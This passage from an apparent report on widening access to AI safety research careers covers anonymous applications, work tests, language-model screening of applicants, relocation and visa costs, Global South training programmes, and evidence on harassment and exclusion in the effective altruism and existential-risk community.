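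Other trials have had better results. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review by the German labour economics institute IZA, covers experiments in six countries. In most of them, minority candidates were as likely to get an interview as comparable majority candidates when applications were anonymous. The effect on job offers is less certain, because employers may still discriminate when they meet the candidates. When part of Gothenburg's city administration in Sweden adopted anonymous applications, women received more job offers but migrants did not. In a Dutch city, minority and majority candidates were equally likely to receive offers whether or not applications were anonymous.

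The trial most like research hiring took place at a European economics institute recruiting postdoctoral researchers. The institute wanted to hire more women, but making applications anonymous reduced the share of women it invited to interview. IZA concludes that anonymity helps a group if employers were discriminating against it before, hurts the group if they were favouring it, and changes little if they were treating everyone alike.

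MATS seems closest to the last case. Its review for cohort 10 was centralised and partly blind. Women went from slightly ahead of men in cohorts 7 to 9 (8.4% against 8.1%) to slightly behind in cohort 10 (7.0% against 8.3%). This shift of 1.6 percentage points against women has a confidence interval from −2.4 to 5.6, so it could easily be chance. MATS also changed several things at once, so even a clear shift would be hard to attribute to blinding.

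An AI safety employer that wants to try blinding should first compare its own selection rates and decide what to hide. Much of a researcher's application consists of papers, code and referees, which all identify the person, but removing them would leave little to judge. Blinding therefore suits short written answers and test results better than whole applications. IZA found that a standard form works well for hiding details, while blacking them out on finished applications is slow and prone to error.

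### Work tests

In a work test, the applicant does a sample of the job. This should help people without famous employers or referees, provided the test measures something that matters in the job.

MATS's experience with CodeSignal, a commercial coding test it used for several rounds, shows why selection tests need checking against later performance. In cohorts 7 to 9, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found almost no relation between fellows' test scores and mentors' later ratings. The correlations in the three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, each from about 60 or 70 fellows.

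MATS treats this as a firm result and a reason to drop or play down the test, but the evidence is a little weaker than that because only people who got in have ratings. Fellows who got in with poor coding scores presumably had other strengths, such as unusually good research ideas, which would lower the correlation between scores and ratings even if coding skill is useful. The test might still be good at identifying people who could not have coped, but it is much harder to justify using it to choose between two competent applicants.

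A test of research taste, meaning the ability to tell which projects are worth doing, looks more promising. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that scores on the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the overall application score did, and were almost unrelated to that score. So the test seems to measure something that the graded application misses. It is still unknown whether the test predicts good research, because mentors had not yet rated cohort 10 when MATS did the analysis. There also seems to be no published comparison of men's and women's results on either test.

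Tests also take up applicants' time, which a student can spare more easily than a parent with a full-time job. In the winter 2027 round, MATS asks for a few hours of writing and a 20-minute reasoning test at the start. Applicants who reach the empirical work test then spend three to five hours on a coding assessment, and mentors may add their own interviews and tests.

Some employers MATS interviewed want four-week work trials, which they think would let them assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does. A month of real work would let an unknown candidate build the sort of evidence that now comes from shared work. But someone with a job would have to leave it or use up a year's holiday, so trials would widen access only for people who could take that risk.

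No test will make selection precise. In cohorts 7 to 9, all the information in MATS applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. MATS concludes that fine distinctions among the best applicants are largely guesswork. If so, a programme could choose among near-equal candidates partly to widen its range of backgrounds and lose very little expected quality.

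### Language models that read applications

MATS is unusual in having published how its automated screening performed. In cohort 10, a language model recommended applicants to each stream, and mentors made the final choice. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applicant-stream pairs. Mentors ranked the applicant in 251 (3%) of the 8,340 pairs the model recommended and in six (0.7%) of the 803 it recommended against.

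MATS stresses that 97.7% of mentors' choices had a favourable recommendation from the model. But the model recommended 91% of all pairs, so approving pairs at random at the same rate would have caught about 91% of the choices. Mentors could also see the recommendations, which may have influenced their choices. The main limitation is that the comparison includes only people who reached the last stage, so it can't show how many good applicants the earlier screening and grading rejected, or whether women were overrepresented among them.

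Researchers usually test language models for hiring bias by giving them identical CVs under different names, as in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The largest recent audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no gender gap or a preference for women, and either no racial gap or a preference for Black candidates of up to 3 percentage points.

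A second audit found bias in the opposite direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six downloadable models and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Language that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered female candidates' scores, and language that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Wording that hinted outsiders were unwelcome had a considerably larger effect, lowering the scores of non-white candidates.

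The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's gender or race. Most real applications have no such label, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two audits. The audits also tested different models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect its result about as much as demographic bias does.

An organisation can't learn whether its own screening is fair by reading about another organisation's. It can test it for bias with little effort by running past applications through the system again with the names and pronouns changed. MATS has more than 2,000 applications from cohort 10 alone. Comparing each application with its altered copy would reveal a much smaller bias than comparing male and female applicants can. The test would not detect bias against things that correlate with gender or nationality, such as a career break or an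 unfamiliar university.

Writing style may affect who is chosen. MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, and it flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it could check. Mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their views on AI risk was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation was judged to be human-written. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* does not establish whether reviewers marked flagged answers down or the answers were worse. MATS warns that the tool may wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use AI only to correct their English. It could check for this by comparing native and non-native speakers, and it could tell applicants in advance what help they may use.

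## Where people live: relocation, visas, money and regional programmes

Most places are in a handful of cities, so an applicant who is offered one may still be unable to take it up. MATS runs mainly in Berkeley and London, and many other employers are in the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge. Jehn and colleagues found that most GCR research comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa describes AI safety research as increasingly global but still largely confined to a small number of American and European institutions.

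Researchers who share an office find collaborators easily and learn who does good work, and employers in this field rely heavily on that knowledge. This puts people who live elsewhere at a disadvantage. A graduate in Ohio or Manchester may have to move too, but can move to Berkeley or London respectively without a visa and go home if a parent falls ill. A graduate in Nairobi or São Paulo usually can't do either.

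### What three months away costs

The best-funded fellowships cover most of the obvious expenses. MATS, for example, adds housing, food and travel to its $19,200 stipend. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a newer scheme in Cape Town, pays less. The University of Cape Town advertised $3,000 a month for three months, plus accommodation and flights from anywhere in the world (*Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation*, 2025).

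Suppose a software engineer in Nairobi earns $2,500 a month after tax and has to resign to attend a fellowship. She pays a relative $500 a month to look after her child and spends $500 on a visa and documents. The table uses each fellowship's actual stipend to compare attending with staying in her job.

| | MATS in Berkeley or London | Cape Town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stipend | +$19,200 | +$9,000 |
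| Lost salary | −$7,500 | −$7,500 |
| Childcare | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Visa and documents | −$500 | −$500 |
| Position on the last day | +$9,700 | −$500 |
| Position after four more months without work | −$300 | −$10,500 |

The table leaves out her rent in Nairobi because she would pay it either way. It also leaves out tax, which could make a large difference. A 30% tax on the stipend would reduce her gain by the last day of MATS to $3,940.

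With the same childcare and visa costs, anyone who earns more than about $5,700 a month after tax would lose money by going to MATS, and the threshold for Cape Town is about $2,300. An engineer in São Paulo earning $4,000 a month would gain $5,200 from MATS and lose $5,000 in Cape Town. A student with no salary and no dependants would gain money in both places, which is one reason fellowships suit students better than experienced professionals.

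Many people can afford a well-funded fellowship while it lasts, but the larger financial risk comes afterwards. MATS's extension funding reduces that risk for the fellows who get it. Someone who doesn't get an extension needs savings or a family that can help, and someone whose family depends on her salary may reasonably turn the fellowship down.

Applicants also bear the cost of preparing before they are offered a place. Two hundred hours of courses, practice projects and applications would be worth about $3,100 at the Nairobi engineer's hourly wage, assuming she works 160 hours a month and could have been paid for the extra time. Most people who spend this time preparing don't win a place.

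### Costs that remain after the stipend

Funding for childcare doesn't make it acceptable to leave a young child or a sick parent for three months. Part-time remote programmes are the main alternative. Carreras con Impacto, which trains Latin American students online, asks its mentees for at least 10 hours a week over 14 weeks. That minimum adds up to 140 hours, less than a month of full-time work, so the programme can't teach as much as a fellowship, but people can do it in the evenings without leaving their jobs.

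Access to computing power is a large, hidden difference between places. MATS gives fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing on its technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* budgets about $20,500 per fellow for three months, of which 2%, or roughly $410, is for computing. The actual gap was smaller because the cloud company Lambda also gave the Cape Town programme computing. A researcher working alone in Nairobi has neither budget, and may sensibly choose governance or theory over experiments on large models.

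Some governments have begun to offer access to computing. The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* (2026) reports that the two countries granted it to 130 African innovators at a forum in Nairobi in February. The scheme is for start-ups, so it may not help a safety researcher who wants to test a model for deception and has no product to sell.

Many people meet future colleagues at conferences, but a flight from South America to London or San Francisco can cost a student several months' living expenses. Regional conferences are a cheaper substitute. The *EAGxLATAM 2024 Retrospective* reports that 253 people attended an effective altruism conference in Mexico City and made over 1,500 connections at $83 each, which implies a total cost of about $125,000, or roughly $490 per attendee. The cost per connection was 63% lower than the year before. Cost per connection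 alone isn't enough to compare the two kinds of conference, because meeting another student in Mexico City is worth less to a job-seeker than meeting a research lead who is hiring.

Language adds to these barriers. Most of the field's papers, courses and application forms are in English, so people who read English slowly need more time to prepare. Carreras con Impacto teaches in Spanish and publishes its mentees' projects in both languages. This lets people find out whether the subject interests them before they work on their English, though they will still need English to work for most existing employers.

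Remote work would avoid relocation, visas and much of the strain on families. MATS prefers fellows to come in person and allows remote participation for "exceptional candidates on a case-by-case basis". In effect, an applicant who can't travel may have to be better than one who can. The preference has practical reasons, including time zones. In January, 9 a.m. in Berkeley is 8 p.m. in Nairobi, though São Paulo is only three hours behind London. Remote fellows also miss the conversations in which people change projects or hear about jobs.

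A remote fellowship might preserve most of the career benefit of an in-person one, because the fellow still meets regularly with a mentor who can later write a reference. No one seems to have published a comparison of remote and in-person fellows, so employers and programmes are relying on their impressions.

### Visas

A visa refusal or delay can stop someone from joining a programme that has accepted them and agreed to pay them. The best-known cases come from AI research in general. In 2018 Canada refused or delayed visas for dozens of researchers, many of them African, who were due in Montreal for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. This happened again on a smaller scale the next year. ICLR, a similarly prominent conference, met in Rwanda in 2023, so many African researchers avoided a difficult visa application.

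No one seems to have counted visa refusals among people accepted to AI safety fellowships, but the organisers clearly expect visa problems. In *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship*, Impact Academy offers in-person placements "subject to visa" and promises that fellows whose visas are late can work from shared offices elsewhere. This is a sensible precaution against delay, but a fellow who never gets a visa still can't work in person with the host team.

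A proclamation in June 2025 barred most citizens of 12 countries, including Sudan and Iran, from entering the United States, and the government added more countries in December. Applicants covered by the ban can't enter, however able or well funded they are. MATS also has fellows in London, so someone who can't enter the United States may be able to join there, but only if Britain grants a visa and a suitable mentor can supervise from London.

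In September 2025, President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main American work visa for graduates in specialised jobs, for which an employer has to apply. A three-month fellow would not normally need an H-1B, but might need one if an American organisation then wanted to hire them. According to *H-1B Proclamation Analysis*, the fee applied to new petitions for people who were outside the United States and did not have a valid H-1B visa.

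The rule therefore favoured foreigners who were already in the country. Employers could usually avoid the fee when hiring a Kenyan who had just finished a degree at Stanford, but not when hiring an equally good Kenyan who had studied in Nairobi. An AI company might pay $100,000 for a researcher it badly wanted, but a small non-profit could cover the full cost of almost five fellows in Cape Town with the same money.

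Employers have had trouble knowing whether they owe the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). By 12 June, a temporary pause in his order had allowed the government to charge the fee again (University of Michigan International Center, *Federal Judge Blocks $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visa Applications*, 2026). On 24 July, an appeals court refused to keep the fee in force during the appeal (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

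The president then extended the requirement for another year (Jacob, 2026, *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*). By 1 October a second federal judge had blocked it, citing concerns about how the government made the rule (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). The fee's legality remains unsettled because a different court had found it within the president's powers. Littler's *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy* reports that this case has gone to the appeals court in Washington, and describes the policy as a significant deterrent to employers.

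Uncertainty may deter employers even while they don't have to pay. If two candidates are nearly equal and one might cost an extra $100,000 depending on a judge's ruling, a cautious manager will choose the other. That choice would not show up in visa statistics.

Most people who come to Britain for more than six months pay a yearly health surcharge for each family member, and they must pay for the whole stay in advance. A single graduate can often afford this, but a researcher with a partner and two children needs several times as much money before the first payday.

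### Programmes in the Global South

Organisers in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) have tried to avoid these costs by training people closer to home. Their programmes range from online courses to full-time fellowships. The table covers three for which participant numbers and some costs are public.

| Programme | People | Money | What followed |
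| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condor Camp, South Africa, November 2024 | 24 at a seven-day camp | $61,004 spent | 8 applied for entry-level places, 2 reached later stages |
| Carreras con Impacto, results published in 2024 | about 236 finished a course, 10 projects had mentors | $189,000 grant, period not stated | two mentees co-founded a Colombian AI safety group |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town, 2026 | 10 for three months | about $20,500 per fellow planned | too early to tell |

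None of these programmes had a comparison group. The money column is only a rough guide, because a grant can pay for several activities and a one-week camp teaches far less than a three-month fellowship.

Condor Camp, which began with university students in Brazil, has the most detailed follow-up. Its *AI Safety Camp South Africa* describes a survey of two Brazilian cohorts, one six months after their camp and the other twelve. About 70% responded. Of the respondents, 32% said they had moved towards careers in AI safety, 25% were building local communities and 23% had done some research. Only 4% held what Condor Camp counts as AI safety positions.

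The 4% figure is generous, because one of the two examples given is a place on the SPAR training programme. If none of the people who didn't respond to the survey had found a position, the overall figure would be 2.8%. But six to twelve months is a short time for an undergraduate to find a research job, so the figure might be higher in a later survey.

The South African camp cost about $2,540 per participant. (Its listed expenses total about $66,400 rather than the stated $61,004, so the true figure may be nearer $2,770.) If 4% of participants eventually took positions, as in Brazil, the cost per position would be roughly $64,000. That isn't obviously bad value for a new researcher, but the estimate holds only if the camp caused all of those careers. In the latest Brazilian cohort, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without the programme, though people who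 have just enjoyed a free week are poorly placed to judge this.

Carreras con Impacto, by contrast, reaches many people cheaply and then mentors a few. *Carreras con Impacto* (Malagon, 2024) describes the programme as preparing Latin American students for careers concerned with catastrophic and existential risks. It received 1,449 applications for its online courses and accepted 351 people, 67% of whom finished. Students then submitted 62 project proposals, and 10 went through the 14-week mentoring programme. The subjects included AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, which makes it one of the few regional programmes to cover GCR broadly.

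In a survey, 63.6% of mentees said they would not otherwise have learned about global catastrophic risks or how to set priorities among problems, and 72.7% said they would not have carried out their project. These percentages match 7 and 8 people out of 11, so they are less precise than they look. The second answer is unsurprising, because few students write a research report without a supervisor, and it doesn't show whether the mentees will work in the field. The scheme continued after the first cohort, and Pardo Mendoza (2025) produced a project on synthetic media and disinformation in its mentoring phase.

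The Cape Town fellowship is the most similar of the three to MATS. AI Safety South Africa, formerly AI Safety Cape Town, ran it from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one applicant in 100 was accepted. The mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and other institutions. Fellows could work with well-known researchers abroad and get daily in-person help from research managers in Cape Town.

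The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Six of those eight countries are outside Africa, so at most four fellows came from Africa. The programme diversified where AI safety research happens more clearly than it opened the field to Africans. However, it did give a place to someone from Sudan who might well have been unable to enter the United States.

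Smaller groups work with much less money. AI Safety Nepal budgeted $5,527 for a five-week fellowship and $5,500 for three months of project mentoring. Together, these come to little more than half the cost of one Cape Town fellow. In Kenya, ILINA runs a junior research fellowship whose governance track covers seven areas, including advice to African policymakers on rules that serve AI safety. Figures on what its former fellows do now are harder to find.

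A regional programme can bring in new countries and still draw on their wealthiest and best-educated families. Condor Camp's organisers, for example, planned to recruit through Africa's top universities, and one of their successes in Brazil was a class on interpretability at a prestigious institution in Rio de Janeiro. Online courses with open applications are more likely to reach people outside this group, provided they have a reliable connection and free time.

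### Training without jobs

Many graduates of these programmes then find that nobody nearby is hiring. Condor Camp asked its South African participants about their concerns at the start and end of the week. The number worried about lacking knowledge fell from 15 to 8, and the number unsure of their career path fell from 11 to 8, but the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. The camp seems to have been unable to solve the funding problem, though worry about it probably rose just because participants were better informed by the end.

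One common response is to organise for others. Six of the 24 South African participants later founded student groups at two universities, and a quarter of the Brazilian respondents were building communities. The Colombian group grew out of Carreras con Impacto in the same way. A new region needs some organisers, and a student who starts a group may help many people. But if most graduates of training programmes run more training programmes, the number of people looking for research jobs will keep growing faster than the number of jobs.

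Contracts from abroad can create some jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded AI Safety South Africa $134,000 for research on evaluating AI systems, and two of the 24 camp participants later worked on evaluations for the institute through the South African group. This work lets a researcher earn a living in Cape Town while building a record that employers elsewhere recognise, but it depends on one foreign government's research budget.

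Another approach is to train people who already have jobs to return to, so nobody has to create posts for them. By January 2026 Strathmore University in Nairobi had taken two cohorts of regulators and other officials through an AI policy fellowship, according to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026). allAfrica's *Nigeria* reports on a pan-African programme with 55 graduates, whose leader said its real impact would be measured in "decisions taken in ministries, agencies, universities, and regulatory institutions". Both programmes deal with AI governance in general, however, and severe risks may be only a small part of what they teach.

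### Helping people move or building institutions

Some organisers think the quickest way to bring talented people into the field is to help them reach the places where it already exists. Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, for example, pays scientists and engineers from anywhere to spend three to six months at organisations such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley or the UK's AI Security Institute, with the possibility of a job there afterwards. It also offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate.

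Relocation deals directly with employers' preference for people they know, and a talented researcher doesn't have to wait ten years for a local employer to appear. But a government can refuse the visa, and each researcher who leaves could have trained the next group at home. For example, two of the people whom AI Safety South Africa helped into the field went to BlueDot Impact, a British organisation, and MATS, an American one.

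AI Safety South Africa argues for building institutions instead. It presents Cape Town as a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs, a route into research for Africans, and an option for people who face strict visa rules elsewhere. The cost argument is fairly strong. A Cape Town fellow's entire budget is only slightly larger than the MATS stipend alone, and MATS also pays for housing, food and computing. But part of the saving comes from paying fellows less, so the Nairobi engineer would receive a smaller stipend in Cape Town than at MATS.

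Local institutions can also study questions that researchers in California are unlikely to choose, such as how a country that imports its AI systems should regulate them. The University of Cape Town now hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened in 2025 (fundsforNGOs, *South Africa Hosts Launch of Africa’s AI Safety, Peace, and Security Hub*, 2025). The university lists training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries, among the hub's intended or achieved outcomes. The numbers are round, so they seem more like targets than counts.

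An institution's location doesn't determine whom its work serves. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which studies global catastrophic risk in the Spanish-speaking world, spent part of 2024 helping to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This gave Spanish-speaking researchers a say in rules that affect companies worldwide, but the work was still on European policy, probably because the opportunity was there.

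Most people don't have to choose permanently between relocating and staying where they are. A machine-learning researcher who needs close supervision may gain most from a year in London, while someone who wants to advise the Kenyan government needs to know Kenyan officials. Funders face a harder choice. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* records a grant of $652,465, after an earlier one of $301,197, and its *Carreras con Impacto Mentorship Program and Online Courses* records $189,000 for that programme.

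The larger Condor Camp grant would have paid for about 32 fellows in Cape Town at the planned cost. The Cape Town programme took ten of more than 1,000 applicants, so in regions where people already know about the field and want to join it, another paid research post would probably do more than another course. Introductory camps are still useful, because some of their students would never have applied to a fellowship, and many of the Cape Town applicants already had connections to places like Oxford and Stanford.

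## Treatment at work and in the community

People who join the field may still leave if others in it treat them badly. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety staff about this, so the evidence comes from existential risk researchers, effective altruists and AI workers in general.

### Exclusion in existential risk research

For *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, SJ Beard, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and Suzy Levy, a diversity consultant, asked people in the field about their experiences. They used a short survey, which opened in November 2022, and about a dozen interviews, some with CSER staff.

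They found many forms of marginalisation, with subtle and complex effects. Few researchers felt confident dealing with diversity and inclusion, and the field was struggling to respond to "high profile unfolding events". These probably included the controversies of early 2023, which began soon after the survey opened.

According to CSER's summary, *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, some interviewees had trouble getting funding, and some were becoming unwilling to ask certain bodies for it. Those who didn't ask could lose useful contacts as well as money, or have to limit their work. In AI safety, one foundation probably provides well over half of philanthropic funding, so a researcher who won't apply to it has few alternatives.

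People can also fear losing funding because of their opinions. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their 2021 critique of the field. Some of the disagreement was about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. This fear can keep people quiet even if funders would never retaliate.

A dozen interviews can show that a problem exists and how it affects people, but not how common it is. If a problem affects a share p of a field, the chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen people has experienced it is:

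1 − (1 − p)¹²

If interviewees are chosen at random, 12 interviews have a 93% chance of including someone who has experienced a problem that affects a fifth of the field, but only a 46% chance if the problem affects a twentieth. Even if six of the 12 had experienced a problem, the true share of the field could plausibly be from 21% to 79%.

Beard and Levy's interviewees were not a random sample either. CSER's *New Survey into Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies* (2022) invited responses from members of the community and from people who felt it had excluded or marginalised them, and respondents could volunteer for an interview. This was a sensible way to learn about exclusion, but any estimate it gave of how many people feel excluded would be too high.

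Beard and Levy make recommendations in five areas: representation, how researchers construct their research, funding and leadership, respectful dialogue, and research culture. A centre like CSER can change its own culture, but it can do little about a researcher's fear of a large donor. CSER's director responded that making the community more inclusive was one of the centre's top priorities and a key goal of its 2024 conference.

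### Bostrom's apology

On 9 January 2023 Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute, published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list 26 years earlier, as a student. The email said that Black people were less intelligent than white people and included a racial slur. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting, denied that it had ever represented his views and said that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He published the email himself because he expected someone else to use it in a smear campaign.

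The apology caused further controversy. Bostrom wrote that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". Some academics found his answers evasive, according to the Guardian article *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Scholars often decline to judge questions outside their expertise, but he was apologising for a claim about Black people's intelligence, and a reader could reasonably expect him to say whether he thought any of it was true.

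The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main community-building organisation, condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible". EdCentral reported that Oxford condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to an extract he added to his statement. His institute closed the following year, but the email was not the only cause, since the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring several years earlier.

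Nobody seems to have measured how the episode affected Black researchers or applicants. In the online debate that followed, a member of the effective altruism forum who almost never posted wrote that debating race and IQ was exceptionally tough emotionally, and did not plan to take part in any long discussion. If the people most affected by a debate tend to avoid it, those who remain may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone objects.

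### Allegations of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected with effective altruism alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents from the time. Many of the alleged incidents took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. One of the accused men denied the allegations against him and said his accusers had other motives.

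Several of the accounts involved men with influence over careers. One woman said that a man whose role included steering promising students towards jobs had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, and that she then discovered he expected her to stay in his home. Many of the women asked for anonymity because so few people and organisations control the movement's best jobs. One woman criticised the movement's culture on its forum in November 2022 and removed her post after hostile replies.

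Several women said the popularity of polyamory, in which people have more than one partner with everyone's knowledge, encouraged men who controlled opportunities to draw younger women into uncomfortable relationships. But TIME also noted that plenty of people, including many women, enthusiastically choose polyamory. The difference in power is probably the larger problem, since a student who depends on a man for her first job may find it hard to refuse him whether or not he has other partners.

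A member of CEA's community health team, which handles complaints, told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year over seven years. They ranged from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement was responsible, since an accused person might have attended only one event years earlier.

### Whether harassment is more common than elsewhere

One member of the movement later tried to find out whether sexual misconduct was unusually common in effective altruism. The community health team had reported handling 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, and the member judged that three to six of them clearly involved sexual misconduct. In a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, that is 0.03% to 0.13% a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive reports equal to about 0.6% to 2% of their populations each year.

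These figures depend heavily on how willing people are to report. Suppose 5% of people in one community experience harassment in a year and 2% of them report it, while in another community 2% experience it and half of them report it. The first community has 2.5 times as many people harassed per capita but a tenth as many reports. Improving a complaints system can also increase reports.

A woman who replied to the analysis described how this could happen. Someone had flirted with her inappropriately at more than half of the roughly ten effective altruism conferences she had attended but, as far as she could recall, at none of about 20 other professional conferences. She reported none of these incidents because each seemed minor, reporting looked like a burden, and she wanted to stay on good terms with some of the men. She was also unsure of the rules, because the movement is both a professional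 network and a group of friends. She thought matters had improved in recent years.

Another woman guessed that the movement was better than average. Someone who had worked in Washington said the response to harassment at an AI policy event was more helpful than anything she would have expected in industry. These accounts conflict, but all could be accurate, since people attend different events and compare them with different workplaces.

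An older survey of Scott Alexander's blog readers is also inconclusive. Among women, 18% of effective altruists and 20% of others reported having ever been sexually harassed at work. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. Effective altruists tend to be young, so they have had less time to experience harassment, and the question covered harassment anywhere, not just in the effective altruism community. Alexander doubted that the results supported any conclusion.

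CEA began two projects that could have produced better evidence. *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* describes an analysis of existing surveys, event feedback and complaints. CEA also conducted about 40 interviews in 2023. Then Moss (2023), in *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, invited effective altruists to complete a separate survey, requested by CEA, on sexual harassment and gender-related experiences. Neither set of results seems to have been published. People would probably learn more from the totals, with enough detail removed to protect respondents, than from further argument about complaint statistics.

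### Satisfaction among people who stay

The EA Survey is the clearest evidence of how members feel about the movement as a whole. Their average satisfaction was 7.11 out of 10 in 2024, slightly below 7.26 in 2020. Respondents who did not describe themselves as men were less satisfied than men, while white respondents and others were about equally satisfied.

| 2024 EA Survey | Men | Everyone else | White | Not white |
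| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.24 | 6.88 | 7.13 | 7.22 |
| Average likelihood of staying three years, out of 7 | 5.58 | 5.41 | 5.53 | 5.54 |
| Said involvement had harmed their mental health | 13.5% | 16% | 15.6% | 10.6% |

The gender gap in satisfaction is statistically significant but small. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time. The gaps in satisfaction and expected length of stay remained after the analysts adjusted for other characteristics, such as how involved people were.

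The survey missed people who had already left, which can make a community look happier than it is. Suppose 80 women rate their satisfaction at 7.5 and another 20, whom colleagues have treated badly, rate it at 3, for an average of 6.6. If those 20 leave, the next survey will average 7.5, although nobody's treatment has improved.

White and other respondents gave similar answers, which is mildly encouraging, but this result has the same limitation. The single figure for everyone who is not white also combines groups with different experiences. It would not show, for example, whether someone of Asian descent working in California and a Black researcher in Britain reacted differently to Bostrom's email.

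### Working conditions in AI at large

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* reports a survey with more detail on everyday treatment, though it covers AI in general. Groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI ran the survey from November 2023 to March 2024 and received 796 complete responses. Most respondents were satisfied with their workplace overall. Questions about pay, being able to disconnect from work, and reporting misconduct without fear of retaliation drew some of the least favourable answers.

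About 48% of the sample had experienced microaggressions, which are subtle slights or insults based on a person's membership of a group. This overstates the rate in AI as a whole, partly because women made up 61% of the sample. Among women and people of other minority genders, 313 of 514 (61%) had experienced them, compared with at most 71 of 239 men (30%). In a workforce that was 22% women, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 37%.

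Even the corrected figure may be too high. The organisers advertised mainly through groups for underrepresented people, whose members may be more interested in the subject or have more to report. They also offered prizes to attract others, and some of those people may have rushed through the questions. The gap between men and women is more informative than either total, but it could also be wrong if the women who responded had worse experiences than other women and the same was not true of the men.

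About 19% of respondents (152 people) had thought at least several times in a year about leaving their employer over diversity, equity and inclusion issues. Women and people of other minority genders made up 77% of this group, compared with 70% of all respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no major difference by race. Disabled respondents thought about leaving significantly more often than others.

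The 92 people with a disability or chronic condition also had the most trouble asking for help. About 46% did not feel comfortable discussing physical or cognitive challenges with their employer, and 41% were not confident that they could request adjustments without harming their career. An employer that receives no requests may therefore still have disabled staff who are afraid to make one.

Sixty-seven respondents worked at Google DeepMind, which employs many AI safety researchers. Their answers were slightly more favourable than those of respondents at other employers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few of the 67 are likely to have worked on safety, so the result is weak evidence of how safety teams treat people.

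### Whether women and people of colour leave more often

If women leave faster than men, that alone could explain why recent EA Survey cohorts contain more women than older ones. Suppose 35 women and 65 men join a movement every year, and 15% of the women and 10% of the men leave each year.

| Years since joining | Women remaining | Men remaining | Women's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35 | 65 | 35% |
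| 5 | about 16 | about 38 | 29% |
| 10 | about 7 | about 23 | 23% |

A survey would show many more women among recent arrivals than among people who joined ten years ago, even though recruitment had never changed. Women would eventually make up about 26% of the movement, which is close to the actual figure in 2024, but many other combinations of recruitment and departure would produce the same result.

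Women probably leave effective altruism somewhat more often than men. In London, women were less likely than men to return after a first event, and in the 2024 survey, people who were not men rated themselves slightly less likely to stay. Women's share of the movement has been flat since 2018, which also suggests that they leave more often. This evidence is not conclusive, because the London records are old and mostly concern people who had barely joined, and the survey measures only intentions.

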